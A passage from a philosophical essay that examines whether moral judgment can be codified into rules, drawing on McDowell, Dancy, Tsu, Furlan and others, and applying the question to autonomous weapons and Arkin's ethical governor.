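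Someone who relies on that claim can still question the comparison. A wrongful attack may kill one person or forty, but either counts as one attack in the percentages. A machine that can't weigh lives against military advantage might carry out fewer wrongful attacks but kill more people in each. If each of the soldier's wrongful attacks killed one person and each of the machine's killed five, the soldier would have killed 200 people wrongfully and the machine 250. They may also doubt that the 5 percent rate would hold in a town unlike those where the army had tested the machine, because people fall back on judgment precisely when a situation is new to them. The army might not have to choose between the two, since a soldier who had the machine's sensor readings but made the decision himself might make fewer empirical mistakes, though he would still be slow.

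These points are serious, but they are all about results, so evidence could answer them. If the machine saved lives on balance, the argument's only remaining objection would be the added premise that something without moral judgment should not choose whom to attack.

### Would it hold for every future machine?

Purves and colleagues present their objection as non-contingent, even though it depends on two claims that may be false, that moral judgment cannot be codified and that machines cannot exercise such judgment. They accept that they may be wrong, but answer that if the claims are true, they "hold for future iterations of AI into perpetuity", and in every possible world that contains minds and morality.

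We can be unsure of a claim that, if true, could never have been false. Mathematicians don't know whether every even number greater than two is the sum of two primes, but if it is, no invention will change that. An objection that relied on such a claim would be uncertain but not temporary.

The claim that moral judgment is not codifiable would, if true, be permanently true in what Arandjelović calls its stronger form, that no set of rules could do the job. In the weaker form, the rules exist but are too complicated to be practicable, and a large computer might be able to use a rulebook too long for any human. The premise about machines is less clearly permanent, because it is partly a claim about how people build machines, and they may learn to build them differently. The argument's proponents concede that it is at least possible that a machine will one day emulate human moral judgment. In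 a footnote, Danaher suspects that their argument doesn't need to cover all possible worlds, and that it would be enough if such a machine were physically impossible.

Whether a weapon needs moral judgment also depends on what people use it for. Burri (2018), in *What Is the Moral Problem with Killer Robots?*, denies that a machine's targeting decision is always morally flawed just because a machine made it. In a passage that Arandjelović quotes, she writes that a conscientious commander can limit the weapon to situations where it can identify sufficient conditions for permissible killing. This resembles the reply available to Arkin, that armies could restrict the weapons to places with few civilians. If the commander knows that she may lawfully sink every submarine in a stretch of sea, the weapon only has to recognise a submarine.

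Burri's reply shows that fighting a war may require moral judgment even if some tasks in it do not. The argument from uncodifiable moral judgment is much more convincing when applied to a robot that searches and clears the houses in a town than to a weapon that hunts submarines.

### Uncertain premises and a ban

Danaher mainly objects that the premises are much less secure than the paper assumes. He finds it plausible that moral judgment is not codifiable, but "wouldn't bet my life on it", and he distrusts claims about what artificial intelligence can never do, because people tend to disprove them. The paper appeared while the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations, was seeking an international ban. Danaher doubts that anyone could prove such premises well enough to persuade everyone to give up the weapons.

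Doubts about several premises also compound. Suppose someone is 70 percent confident that moral judgment is not codifiable, 70 percent confident that a machine could have moral judgment only if it were codifiable, and 70 percent confident that it is wrong to let something without moral judgment choose whom to attack. If the premises are independent, she should be only about 34 percent confident that all three are true, so she can find each one plausible and still think the argument probably fails.

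Governments can pass most laws without persuading everyone, however, and they sometimes ban things they merely suspect of being harmful. A one-in-three chance that a practice is seriously wrong would be a good reason to avoid it if avoiding it had no downside. But giving up autonomous weapons would do harm if they would have prevented wrongful attacks. A complete ban would also cover uses like the submarine hunt, where the machine may not need moral judgment. *Burden of Proof in the Autonomous Weapons Debate*, an article in the journal *Ethik und Militär*, similarly argues that a single example of an autonomous weapon that plausibly could comply with the law of armed conflict in its intended setting is enough to refute the claim that none ever could.

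Purves and colleagues claim a strong pro tanto reason against letting machines make life-or-death decisions, not an absolute prohibition. They say other considerations could outweigh it, for example if the machines were significantly better, morally, than human soldiers. They grant that in this limited sense every objection to autonomous weapons may be contingent, but insist that theirs would still count when outweighed. So they could accept the use of Danaher's machine, as long as we regarded its lack of judgment as a real moral reason against using it. But a commander can't tell from the word "strong" whether the reason outweighs 150 wrongful attacks, or 15.

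Purves and Jenkins seem to have relied less on codifiability later. In a 2020 survey of what they and Skerker took to be the major deontological objections, the three discussed responsibility, respect and acting for the right reasons, but not codifiability. They still recalled the earlier claim that autonomous weapons cannot make moral judgments, and did not retract it. But they allowed that programmers could give a weapon moral rules, and that a sophisticated weapon might follow the law of armed conflict at least as well as humans do. In their view, the weapon would still lack any understanding of those rules as moral rules, and it could lack that even if someone had codified morality completely.

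## Why think moral competence cannot be captured in rules?

The claim that moral judgment cannot be codified owes a great deal to John McDowell, whose argument for it doesn't mention weapons. In *Virtue and Reason* (1979), he asked what a good person knows that enables him to act well, and concluded that nobody could write it down as a set of rules.

### What a kind person knows

McDowell's example is kindness. A kind person reliably acts kindly when the situation calls for it. He notices that the situation requires this of him and acts for that reason, not by instinct, as a lioness does when she defends her cubs. McDowell calls this a reliable sensitivity and counts what the person notices through it as knowledge. The person need not have the word "kind" in mind, as long as he sees the action as the thing to do.

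This sensitivity has to take in more than other people's feelings. A teacher who gives a weak essay a higher mark than it deserves, to spare its author's feelings, is unfair to the rest of the class. To be kind without doing wrong, she has to notice what the other pupils have a right to and see that in this case it matters more than the author's disappointment. McDowell concludes from conflicts like this that nobody can fully have one virtue without having them all, and that the virtues are a single ability to recognise what situations require.

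A good person has many concerns, which sometimes compete. McDowell describes someone who misses a pleasant party to comfort a friend in trouble. His concern for his friends explains what he did, but not why he acted on that concern rather than another. Wallace (1991), in *Virtue, Reason, and Principle*, a critical study of McDowell's ethics, gives the example of a driver who stops on his way home from work to help a stranger push a car out of the snow. Stopping is good, but it would be wrong if he were taking a badly injured friend to hospital. The same wish to help could explain his stopping in either case. A good driver would see that he should act on his friend's injury instead of stopping.

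McDowell thinks that no reasonably adult moral outlook can be codified in rules. However subtle the code, there would be cases in which "a mechanical application of the rules would strike one as wrong". Suppose we wrote down what the good driver knows as a rule to help strangers unless someone in his care is badly hurt. He would then only have to supply the facts and deduce what to do. But suppose the stranger's car is stuck on a railway crossing and the driver's friend has a broken leg, which can wait five minutes. Under the rule, he should drive on, but he can see that he should stop. He hasn't changed his mind, since he would always have agreed about railway crossings if asked. We could add an exception for them, but McDowell expects that there would always be another case.

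McDowell doesn't prove that a complete code of conduct is impossible. He cites Aristotle's view that the best generalisations about conduct hold only for the most part, and says that to "an unprejudiced eye" a complete code should seem quite implausible. The prejudice is the belief that people can think consistently only if they are guided by a principle that someone could state. If that were true, a good person without a code would just be reacting to one situation after another. McDowell tries to show that the belief is mistaken even about arithmetic, where it seems most plausible.

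### Adding 2

For this he turns to Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations*. A teacher tells a pupil to keep adding 2. The pupil correctly writes 2, 4, 6, 8 and so on up to 1,000, but then writes 1,004 and 1,008. When the teacher objects, the pupil can't see his mistake. He thinks he is going on in the same way as before.

The pupil had written 500 correct numbers, and if asked he might have said that he was adding 2 each time. But this evidence covers only a finite part of an endless series, and it fits equally well with his having understood the instruction as "add 2 up to 1,000 and 4 after that". So it does not establish that he had a mental mechanism that would keep producing the right numbers unless his attention lapsed, which is how we tend to picture understanding "add 2". The teacher could give him a second rule for applying the first, but he might take that in an unexpected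 way too.

McDowell thinks we are right to be confident that a pupil who has got to 1,000 will write 1,002, and he asks what that confidence is based on. The imagined mechanism adds nothing to it, because our only evidence for the mechanism is the behaviour we had already seen. Following the American philosopher Stanley Cavell, he says that our confidence rests on people finding the same things similar, funny or outrageous, and so extending words and instructions to new cases in the same way. McDowell thinks this idea gives us a kind of vertigo, which we avoid by imagining that rules are rails that keep us on course.

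No rule fully specifies how to apply it. Even "add 2" depends on people seeing 1,002 as the next step after 1,000. If arithmetic depends on shared responses of this kind, we can't call moral judgment irrational merely because it does too.

But the pupil's mistake may not show that moral judgment is uncodifiable, because it would then show the same about addition. "Add 2" is as codifiable as anything could be, and a calculator can follow it. McDowell recognizes that mathematics differs from morality here. He accepts that we can deduce each number from the rule and our place in the series, and he says in a note that mathematics has no hard cases. So the number series removes one reason to believe there must be a moral code, but doesn't give us a reason to believe there isn't one.

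He also makes a concession that matters for machines. He allows that a scientist might discover a physiological mechanism in someone and have good grounds for predicting that the person won't write 1,004. He denies only that this explains what it is to understand the instruction. He imagines someone who writes 1,002 and 1,004 as expected, but feels that sheer habit has taken over and that he is no longer going on in the same way. Something is clearly wrong with this person's understanding, but his numbers are still correct. If correct numbers are all we want, the number series gives us no reason to think that a mechanism couldn't supply them.

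### When argument runs out

Moral concepts have hard cases, in which people disagree about whether the concept applies and no argument settles the matter. Suppose a man pays for a poorer friend's dinner in front of the other guests. One guest thinks this was kind and another thinks it was humiliating, though they agree about who paid and what everyone said. In the end, one of them can only ask whether the other saw the friend's face when he put his wallet away.

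McDowell thinks the guests may really disagree and that one of them may be right, even if nothing he could say would force the other to agree. Someone who thinks there must be a code can describe the disagreement in two other ways, both of which McDowell rejects. In the first, the guest who is right has a general formula for kindness but hasn't managed to put it into words. If he did, the other would have to accept his conclusion or turn out to mean something else by "kind". In the second, there is no formula and so no right answer, and the guests are just deciding how to use a word.

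They can still reason with each other. One guest might describe the evening again and mention that the friend had saved up for it, or talk about why we value kindness. This may change the other's mind, and McDowell thinks it counts as argument although it falls short of proof. Their discussion might even suggest a general rule, such as "never help people in a way that humiliates them". But the guests would then disagree about what counts as humiliating. McDowell makes this point only in a note, but it is probably his best support, because it suggests why adding exceptions to a code might never complete it. The exceptions would contain words that take as much judgment to apply as the original rule did.

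Hard cases are less helpful for showing that a code would do worse than a person. A bigot can also say that other people aren't seeing it. McDowell replies that moral reality is very hard to see clearly and that selfish fantasy distorts our view of it, so we should be humble about our judgments. This is good advice, but it doesn't tell us which guest is right. If we can't tell, we can't know whether a code that sided with one of them had made a mistake. Cases like the railway crossing are better evidence against codes, because nearly everyone can see that the rule is wrong.

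Wallace thinks that calling the application of principles "mechanical" caricatures moral theories based on them, since Kantians already accept that applying their principles takes judgment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* likewise describes the skill of the traditional person of principle as "far from mechanical". This is a fair defence of Kant, but it doesn't help a programmer, who needs rules that work without that skill.

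Wallace's other objection is stronger. He accepts that principles may not capture a person's whole conception of a good life. But many philosophers think of morality more narrowly, as a set of limits on what we may do while we pursue whatever we value, and Wallace says that McDowell gives no general reason why those limits couldn't be spelled out. A soldier deciding whether he may shoot a driver at a checkpoint doesn't need a theory of how to live. However, Wallace hasn't shown that anyone can spell out the limits, and the law of armed conflict doesn't do so for proportionality.

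### The argument from patterns

Children learn moral words from a few examples. A girl's parents tell her that it was mean to leave her brother out of a game and to laugh at a boy who fell over, and they briefly explain why. Before long she points out another mean act that nobody had mentioned to her. In *Ethical Particularism and Patterns*, Jackson, Pettit and Smith (2000) argue that abilities like hers show there must be a pattern in the things a moral word applies to.

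Tsu (2012), in *Shapelessness and predication supervenience*, sets out their reasoning. We have finite minds and learn from a finite number of examples, yet we can apply a concept correctly to new cases. The best explanation is that the cases share a feature we have learned to recognize. This feature may be enormously complicated, and we may be unable to state it.

It also need not be a single feature. Wittgenstein held that games have nothing in common except a network of overlapping similarities. Suppose, to simplify, that every game involves competition, skill or make-believe, but none of these is found in all games. Then all games share the property of involving at least one of the three. Wrong actions might share a much longer "either … or" property of this kind. If so, a rule covers them all, even if nobody will ever write it out.

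Jackson and his colleagues add that our moral verdicts depend on the facts. When we hear that someone broke a promise, we think he did wrong. If we then learn that he broke it to save a life, we change our minds, and if we later learn that many more people died because he broke it, we return to our first view. We also expect people to treat similar cases alike. Someone who opposes contraception because it is unnatural has to explain why he doesn't oppose spectacles. If the actions we call wrong shared no pattern, it would be incredible that we picked them out so consistently.

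Because verdicts depend on facts, we must judge two cases alike if they are alike in every factual respect. It doesn't follow that all the different cases we judge wrong share a feature. Tsu gives the example of jade, a word we apply consistently to two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, which differ in structure and chemistry. One could say that all jade shares the feature of being either jadeite or nephrite, but Tsu considers this too trivial to count as a pattern. It would still be enough for a machine that sorts stones. For a moral code, the important question is whether the list of kinds of wrong cases would ever end, which the jade example doesn't settle.

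Moral particularists deny that sound moral judgment depends on a supply of true general principles, and they also have an answer about learning. McDowell gave part of it in 1979. It is remarkable that the girl can go on to new cases after so few examples, but it would be no less remarkable if she had extracted from them a formula that no adult can state. Tsu similarly argues that if the formula is simple, someone should have found it by now, and if it is very complicated, it is hard to see how a child could have learned it. Jonathan Dancy, another particularist, suggests that she might learn something less demanding. According to Smith (2006), in *Particularism, Perception and Judgement*, he thinks that a principle drawn from past cases can remind us of the sort of importance a feature can have.

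Tsu also mentions two theories of how people can use a concept without relying on a feature common to all its cases. In the psychologist Eleanor Rosch's experiments, people took longer to recognise penguins as birds than to recognise robins as birds, which suggests that they learn what is typical of birds rather than what all birds share. The philosopher John Horty thinks people learn defaults, such as that birds fly, and when to set them aside. But likeness to a robin is a kind of pattern, as is a default with its exceptions, and a programmer could try to write either down. The theories therefore count against a feature that all the cases share, but not against every sort of rule.

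A better answer for the particularist is that we may have to share other people's concerns to see what the cases have in common. In Tsu's example, an elderly man puts on a colourful costume and dances for his aged parents. A Chinese onlooker regards this as filial piety. A foreigner might watch several such dances and notice everything they had in common, but still not know why they counted as filial piety. He would be even less able to say whether giving up a job abroad to live near one's parents counted too. On this view, these actions belong together because of how people in that society respond to them.

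This answer shows that Jackson and his colleagues haven't proved that there is a pattern in the facts, but it doesn't rule one out. As Tsu points out, McDowell himself claims only that there need not be one. If there is a pattern that nobody can state, a computer trained on examples might still learn it.

### Four conceptions of virtue

Although Tsu defends particularists against the argument from patterns, he doesn't accept McDowell's case against codes. In a later book chapter he distinguishes four conceptions of virtue, which differ over what part rules play in a virtuous person's reasoning. On the absolute conception, she treats a rule such as "keep your promises" as having no exceptions. On the pro tanto conception, a promise always gives her a reason to keep it, but other reasons can outweigh that one. On the prima facie conception, a promise normally gives her a reason to keep it,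 but in some cases it may give her none, perhaps because the other person tricked her into promising. On the particularist conception, she doesn't rely on a rule about promises and judges each case as it comes.

McDowell writes that we know what to do "by being a certain kind of person", not by applying universal principles. He also holds that a virtuous person doesn't weigh reasons against each other in the usual way. When a brave person sees that he must stand his ground, the danger gives him no reason at all to run away, not even one that is outweighed.

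Tsu argues that virtue is uncodifiable only if we accept McDowell's conception of it. He thinks the absolute conception, on which virtuous people follow strict rules, can withstand the point about following rules and two other objections. He also thinks there is a good case for preferring the pro tanto conception, on which virtuous people weigh reasons, to McDowell's. This seems a fair criticism. If we begin by describing a virtuous person as someone who sees what to do without relying on principles, it's not surprising that we can't find principles she relies on. Someone who holds either of the other conceptions needs a further argument to accept that virtue is uncodifiable.

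A set of pro tanto rules might still be of little use to a machine. Under such rules, promises and injuries would both count, but the driver in the snow would still have to decide which counted for more, unless the rules also gave exact weights for every combination. So Tsu's criticism could be right even if acting well took judgment that nobody can write down. Tsu himself denies, in *Can Morality Be Codified*, that any true and coherent set of principles could codify morality. He defends an extreme form of particularism there, which he distinguishes from McDowell's and Dancy's.

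### Which version survives

McDowell's argument supports the claim that good people manage without consulting a code. It doesn't establish the strongest form of the anti-codifiability thesis, that no finite set of rules, however long, could match a competent person's judgments, because he asserts, but doesn't show, that the exceptions would never end. The weaker claim doesn't rule out a machine that matches those judgments by following rules, just as engineers can build a machine that catches balls by solving equations even though people don't catch them that way.

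A claim between these two is more useful to critics of autonomous weapons and survives the replies. It is that any general moral code people are likely to write will either contain words like "humiliating" or "excessive", which take moral judgment to apply, or sometimes give answers that its own writers reject. *A Particularist but Codifiable Virtue Ethics* holds that virtue ethics can be codified in rules that refer to the virtues. McDowell could accept such rules because, like "be tactful", they help only someone who already has the virtue. The intermediate claim also doesn't require holism about reasons, the view that a feature that counts in favour of one action can count against another.

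This is a claim about what people can write down, and it rests on long experience of rules that turned out to need exceptions, not on a proof. It gives critics good reason to distrust a robot that clears houses by following a written moral code. It doesn't rule out a code for a much narrower task like the submarine hunt, where the commander has already made the moral judgments.

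## Do reasons shift with context so much that principles fail?

McDowell expected every moral code to get some cases wrong, but he didn't say much about why the exceptions would keep coming. Jonathan Dancy thinks they do because the considerations we build codes from don't count in the same way in every case. If he is right, even someone who wrote a code carefully would keep finding exceptions to it.

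### Reasons that change sides

Dancy defends holism about reasons, the view that a feature that counts in favour of an act in one case may count for nothing in another, or even count against it. His entry on particularism in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a non-moral example. If something in front of you looks red, you normally have some reason to believe that it is red. But suppose you think you have taken a drug that makes blue things look red and red things look blue. Then the fact that it looks red is a reason to believe that it is blue, and no reason at all, not even an outweighed one, to believe that it is red.

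He thinks reasons for action work this way too. The fact that something is illegal is usually a reason not to do it, but can be a reason to do it if you want to protest against a law that interferes in private life. A promise usually gives you a reason to keep it, but it is hard to say what reason you have if you promised not to keep your next three promises. It may be considerate to wipe the sweat from someone's brow, but if he is sweating because he is torturing a prisoner, you have no reason to wipe it.

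In the torturer's case, the usual reason disappears altogether. You don't owe the torturer an explanation, whereas you would owe one to a friend if you broke a promise to them in an emergency.

Suppose a man runs towards a military checkpoint. His running is usually a reason for the soldiers to stop him, since he may be carrying a bomb. If someone has just started shooting in the street behind him, it is a reason to let him through. If a guard has just shouted that the gate will close in a minute, it may not matter.

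This example doesn't prove much, though, because running matters only as a sign of what the man is about to do. An opponent of holism could say that the danger he poses always counts in favour of stopping him, and that running is only sometimes a sign of danger. Dancy describes a reply of this kind, in which some reasons derive from others and only the derived ones vary. A better example would be a feature that seems to matter in its own right, such as being an enemy soldier. In battle, that may be why you are allowed to shoot someone. Once he has surrendered, it gives you no reason to shoot him, not even one that mercy outweighs. But an opponent can again say that the threat he posed was the underlying reason all along. The two sides disagree about whether looking for an underlying reason always leads to one that counts the same way everywhere.

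### From holism to particularism

An absolute principle against lying and a pro tanto one both assume that lying makes the same difference every time. If holism is true, we have no reason to expect that. Dancy concludes that moral thought doesn't depend on principles of either kind, though he allows that a few features may happen to count the same way in every case.

He compares what an experienced moral judge knows to our understanding of the word "and". The word usually joins two claims, but it does something different in "two and two make four" and in "John and Mary lifted the boulder". We understand all these uses without having one rule that covers them. In the same way, he thinks, someone can know what differences cruelty tends to make without believing that it always makes the same one.

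Generalists reject the step from holism to particularism. Their main objection, set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016), is that even if a feature counts only under certain conditions, a principle can list those conditions. Kant arguably thought that the fact that an act would make someone happy counts in its favour only when both the happiness and the way of getting it are consistent with the moral law. On this view, happiness is a reason in some cases and not in others, but a principle determines which. For the checkpoint, the principle could be that running counts in favour of stopping a man unless he is fleeing from something or the guards have told him to hurry.

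Dancy replies that the lists tend to grow. Your reason for keeping a promise is at first that you promised, then also that what you promised wasn't immoral, and then also that nobody forced you to promise. He adds that this last condition doesn't count in favour of keeping the promise, but only enables the promise to count, so the full list guarantees that there is a reason somewhere in it without itself being a reason. This may be right about reasons, but it wouldn't matter to an engineer, because a machine that acted only when the guarantee held would do the right thing even if the guarantee isn't a reason.

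His other reply is that if holism is true, any exceptionless principles would be "cosmic accidents", and it would be odd for moral philosophers to look for accidents. Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge, two defenders of principles, answer that this depends on what goodness is. Suppose being good simply is being a pleasure that isn't malicious. Then pleasure counts in some cases and not in others, as holists claim, but the principle that describes this is not an accident.

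So holism shows that a moral code would have to be complicated, but not that nobody could finish one. Moral judgment could also be uncodifiable even if holism were false. To reach a verdict, we have to work out which facts are reasons, and then what those reasons add up to. Holism is about the first step. The philosopher Selim Berker uses the term "combinatorial function" for whatever takes us from all the reasons in a situation to a verdict. If nobody could state that function in finite terms, no code would be complete, even if every reason always counted the same way.

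Berker thinks particularists are committed to saying that nobody could state a general rule for how reasons combine, and that this creates a problem for their account of reasons. They explain a reason as something that "counts in favour" of an act. If we can say nothing general about how reasons combine, it is unclear what "counting in favour" means.

### How much could be written down?

Several philosophers accept some kind of moral principle but don't expect principles alone to be enough for moral judgment. They disagree about how much principles can do, and for a machine that matters more than whether these philosophers are called generalists.

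W. D. Ross thought we could list our basic duties. Furlan (2024), in *Principlism, Uncodifiability, and the Problem of Specification*, counts six: duties that arise from our own past acts, such as keeping promises and making up for wrongs; duties that arise from what others have done for us; and duties to be just, to do good, to improve ourselves and to avoid harming people. Ross meant that these duties always count, even when something else matters more. He called them prima facie duties but later apologised for the term, because it suggests that they may turn out not to count on a closer look.

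Ross thinks we can list the duties that count, but we have to use judgment to decide which count most. An officer deciding whether to destroy an ammunition depot could learn from the list that harming the neighbours counts against it and protecting his own troops counts in favour, but he would still have to judge whether to go ahead. One could try to rank the duties. David McNaughton finds hints in Ross that the duty to avoid harm is stricter than the duty to do good, but he thinks the ranking fails in the end.

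McKeever and Ridge think we could in principle write down much more. They argue that people with practical wisdom couldn't reliably see what to do in situations unlike any they have met unless morality had a manageable pattern. This pattern would consist of a finite number of features that can be reasons and a finite number of conditions that determine, in regular ways, when they count as reasons. A wise person must grasp this pattern at least implicitly. If so, we need judgment only for what we haven't yet put into words. McKeever and Ridge think we should treat a complete set of principles as an ideal to work towards.

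McKeever and Ridge's argument depends on how wise people can be. Some critics answer that moral wisdom is a skill and, like other skills, may fail in completely new circumstances. If even the best moral judges would sometimes make mistakes, we don't need a complete set of principles to explain why they are usually right. *Should Generalism Be Our Regulative Ideal?* (2015) also argues that McKeever and Ridge's assumptions are too controversial, and that particularism gives a more defensible account of sound practical reasoning.

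Others suggest that we stop trying to list the exceptions. Most of us learn as children not to hurt people, and later see that the rule needs sharpening to allow for self-defence, as Väyrynen notes in *Moral Generalism and Moral Particularism*. A hedged principle covers all such exceptions with a single clause. Richard Holton's version is that if an act is a lie, and that's it, then it is wrong. "That's it" means that, given the facts, no other moral principle supersedes this one. Mark Lance and Margaret Little say instead that lying is wrong in normal conditions. Their version also covers games of bluff, where the rule against lying has lost its point rather than been overridden by something more important. Ravi Thakral compares moral principles to sentences such as "tigers have stripes", which can be true even if a few tigers have none.

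These principles let us write down a rule and the fact that it has exceptions, but we need judgment to recognise an exception. Such a principle may be enough for a person, but a weapon with the rule "stop anyone who runs at the checkpoint, in normal conditions" would still have to determine whether conditions were normal. Its programmers could replace the phrase with a list of things its sensors can detect, but then they would be listing exceptions again.

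Christine Swanton combines particularism with rules in a different way. In *A Particularist but Codifiable Virtue Ethics*, the rules name virtues (for example, "be kind"). She also accepts Dancy's view that even the reasons these rules express can count for an act in one case and against it in another. So we could write down a list of virtues, but we would need judgment to see which acts are kind and whether kindness counts in favour of acting in a given case.

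Roger Crisp disagrees with her about the virtues. He thinks lying may or may not count against an act, but dishonesty always does, and that this explains why lying usually matters. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions two possible counterexamples, a spy who is too honest and a platoon leader who is cruel to his soldiers in training so that they will survive battle. Crisp could say the platoon leader is only being harsh. But if we have to decide whether his training was justified before we can call it cruel, a rule against cruelty won't help us decide.

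### Can anyone list the exceptions?

Furlan defends the strongest form of the anti-codifiability thesis, the view that no finite set of rules could fully describe how moral facts depend on other facts. His main target is medical ethics, where Tom Beauchamp and James Childress's four principles (respect for autonomy, doing good, avoiding harm, and justice) have been very influential. When general principles like these conflict or give too little guidance, their defenders often make them more specific. For example, they might change "respect autonomy" to "respect the autonomy of competent patients by following their advance directives when they become ...".

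Furlan accepts that this method could cope with holism if reasons reversed in only a limited number of circumstances. But he thinks the number is large and "likely infinite". There may be infinitely many non-moral facts, which can combine in infinitely many ways, and any new combination might cancel or reverse a reason. No finite principle could list all the exceptions. The philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong had objected that arguments like this show only that humans are bad at writing principles. Furlan replies that if the combinations are infinite, the task is impossible for anyone.

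His conclusion doesn't follow from the number of combinations. A speed limit of 30 miles an hour covers infinitely many possible journeys without a clause for each. The list of exceptions would be endless only if the combinations kept making new kinds of moral difference. Furlan rightly complains that his opponents simply assume the relevant circumstances are limited in number, but he hasn't shown that they are unlimited.

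He also argues that a complete code would be useless even if someone could write it. He compares it to the American tax code, which he says contains 70,000 pages. Each conflict between specific rules would call for another rule, and people would need further rules to apply the ones they had. A computer could handle the length. But people would probably have to write the code, and get it right for situations that none of them had imagined. So this argument supports the claim that survived the objections to McDowell, a more modest one about the codes people are likely to write.

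Jackson and his colleagues objected that if no pattern connected moral words to the facts, we couldn't use those words sensibly. Furlan answers that there is a pattern, but it can't be codified. Nearly all crows are black, but that doesn't guarantee the next one will be. Similarly, he thinks, some kinds of act tend to matter morally, and often in the same way. This reply is sensible, but it means that rules might be right nearly all the time. Whether that is good enough for a weapon depends on how often the rules would fail and what would happen when they did, so an objection based on those failures would be contingent.

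### Supervenience

Nearly everyone in this debate accepts that moral facts supervene on other facts, which means that two cases can't differ morally without differing in some other way. If it was right to let one man through a checkpoint and wrong to let another through, something else must have differed. Perhaps one was armed, or the guards had received a warning.

Supervenience may seem to refute Furlan. If we had a complete description of everything non-moral about a possible world, we could add a verdict on what someone does in it. By supervenience, the verdict must be the same in any world that fits the description. If we did this for every possible world and joined the results, we would have a single statement of which acts are right and which are wrong, with no exceptions.

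This is compatible with Furlan's view because the statement might be infinitely long. If someone tossed a coin forever and we recorded the results, each toss would determine one entry, but there might be no rule that gave the results in fewer words than the record itself. Similarly, supervenience means that the facts determine the answer to each moral question, but it doesn't imply that anyone could sum up those answers.

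The enormous statement wouldn't help anyone decide what to do, either. It requires the same judgment about two checkpoints if they are exactly alike, and no two ever are. Both sides therefore generally agree that it isn't a moral principle. It includes many irrelevant details, such as the grains of sand, and doesn't explain why anything is wrong.

### Acts that are always wrong

Even if Furlan is right about morality as a whole, a few acts might be wrong in every case. Cullity, in *Particularism and Presumptive Reasons*, uses the name "weak particularism" for the view that some considerations count differently from case to case and others never do. A natural example of the second kind is killing a child merely for fun. Dancy answers that such examples are rare and that most of morality still doesn't depend on such principles. That may save particularism, but a short list of things never to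 do would still be very useful to someone programming a weapon.

Chappell (2005), in a review of Dancy's *Ethics without Principles*, argues this point using the example of killing innocent people. Suppose there is a reason against every such act we can imagine, and nothing ever cancels it. Either this is an astounding coincidence, or something about killing innocent people explains it, and then we can state it as a rule. The rule might still be pro tanto, since an absolute prohibition also requires that nothing ever outweighs the reason.

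Dancy objects that absolute principles leave no room for real moral conflict. If an act is wrong under one principle and right under another, one of the principles must be false. This is a good objection to building all of morality out of absolute principles, but it is much weaker against a few prohibitions. You can obey both "never torture" and "never kill prisoners" by doing neither, and there will still be plenty of conflicts among the things you are allowed to do.

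Even a prohibition without exceptions can't always be codified. "Never commit murder" may have no exceptions, but only because we don't call a killing murder if we think it was justified. To apply the rule, we first have to make the moral judgment it was supposed to replace. A prohibition can be codified only if we can tell what it forbids without first deciding what is wrong.

The rule against killing people who are hors de combat does fairly well by this standard. Suppose a patrol behind enemy lines captures a soldier. They can't take him with them, and if they let him go he will report where they are. A particularist would have to look closely at the case, and might conclude that this once they should kill him. Someone who thinks the prohibition absolute would say that they may not kill him because he is a prisoner. If that is right, soldiers or machines only have to recognise that he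 is a prisoner, and don't have to weigh his life against the lives of the patrol.

That can be difficult. An unconscious man may look like one lying in ambush, and it may be unclear whether a wounded man crawling towards a rifle means to use it. But these are questions about what the man can do and is trying to do, not about what his life is worth. A weapon that got them wrong would have made an empirical mistake, the kind that better sensors and software might prevent. So critics who regard the prohibition as absolute can't easily use the anti-codifiability thesis to explain why a machine couldn't follow it.

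Critics who deny that the prohibition on killing prisoners is absolute must instead accept that a person with perfect judgment would occasionally kill a prisoner, and that a machine with a fixed rule would be wrong to spare him in those cases. Few people would count that against the machine. Chappell also points out that nearly all of us are tempted to rationalize acting on bad impulses, and that rules we refuse to reconsider protect us from this. A soldier whose friend has just died is likely to find reasons why his prisoner is an exception, so we might want him to treat the prohibition as absolute even if it isn't.

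But a prohibition only rules out certain acts. The robot clearing a town could spare everyone who had surrendered or was too badly hurt to fight, and still have to decide whether to shoot an armed man with a family sheltering behind him.

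## Can the laws of war be turned into rules a machine could follow?

Even if nobody can turn morality as a whole into rules a machine could follow, it might be enough to do so for the law of armed conflict. A weapon needs rules about whom it may attack, not about every moral question, and governments have already written many of the rules on lawful targets into treaties such as Additional Protocol I.

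We don't expect people to master all of morality to do their jobs. MacIntosh (2016) points out in *Autonomous Weapons and the Nature of Law and Morality* that police officers decide whom to arrest and judges decide who is guilty, and neither has to be able to do the other's work. A robot would likewise need only the part of morality relevant to its task.

The law is only a minimum, though. Schieman (2024), in *LAWS and the Law*, assumes that a weapon must be able to follow the law to be morally acceptable, but adds that an act can be legal and still immoral. Human Rights Watch's example of the child pointing a gun is such a case. Still, a weapon that followed the law perfectly would give critics far fewer cases to object to.

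### Arkin's ethical governor

Arkin, who argued that robots could fight more ethically than human soldiers, tried to show how to make one obey the law. *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems* (Arkin, Ulam and Wagner, 2016) describes a component called an ethical governor, named after the device that kept steam engines running within safe limits. It sits between the robot's control software and its weapons, and it allows, changes or blocks any attack the software proposes.

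The governor works with prohibitions and obligations. The prohibitions come from the law of armed conflict and from the rules of engagement, which are a military's instructions about when its troops may use force. The obligations come only from the rules of engagement. The governor permits an attack only if no prohibition applies and at least one obligation does, so the robot never fires merely because the law allows it to.

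Suppose the control software proposes firing at a man with a rifle near a clinic. Someone must already have authorised lethal force and accepted responsibility for it. The governor turns the sensor readings into true-or-false statements, such as that the robot has identified the man as a combatant, that he is inside the area where it may fight, and that he is close to a medical facility. If the robot isn't certain enough who he is, it doesn't fire, and it may move to get a better look. If he has surrendered or is wounded, it tells friendly troops to take him prisoner. If a prohibition applies, it holds its fire, reports the problem to the operator and makes a new plan.

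Arkin and his colleagues think simple logic is enough for these checks, because the law and the rules of engagement state fairly clearly what soldiers must and must not do. They would want a richer logic for a healthcare robot.

One of their coded rules shows how translating a law into code can change it. The law protects cultural property, including buildings dedicated to religion, art or science, from attack. The coded version forbids the robot to engage a target in proximity to a cultural landmark. A programmer has to decide how many metres count as proximity. The robot will then spare a tank parked beside a museum, which protects the museum, even if the law would allow a careful attack on the tank.

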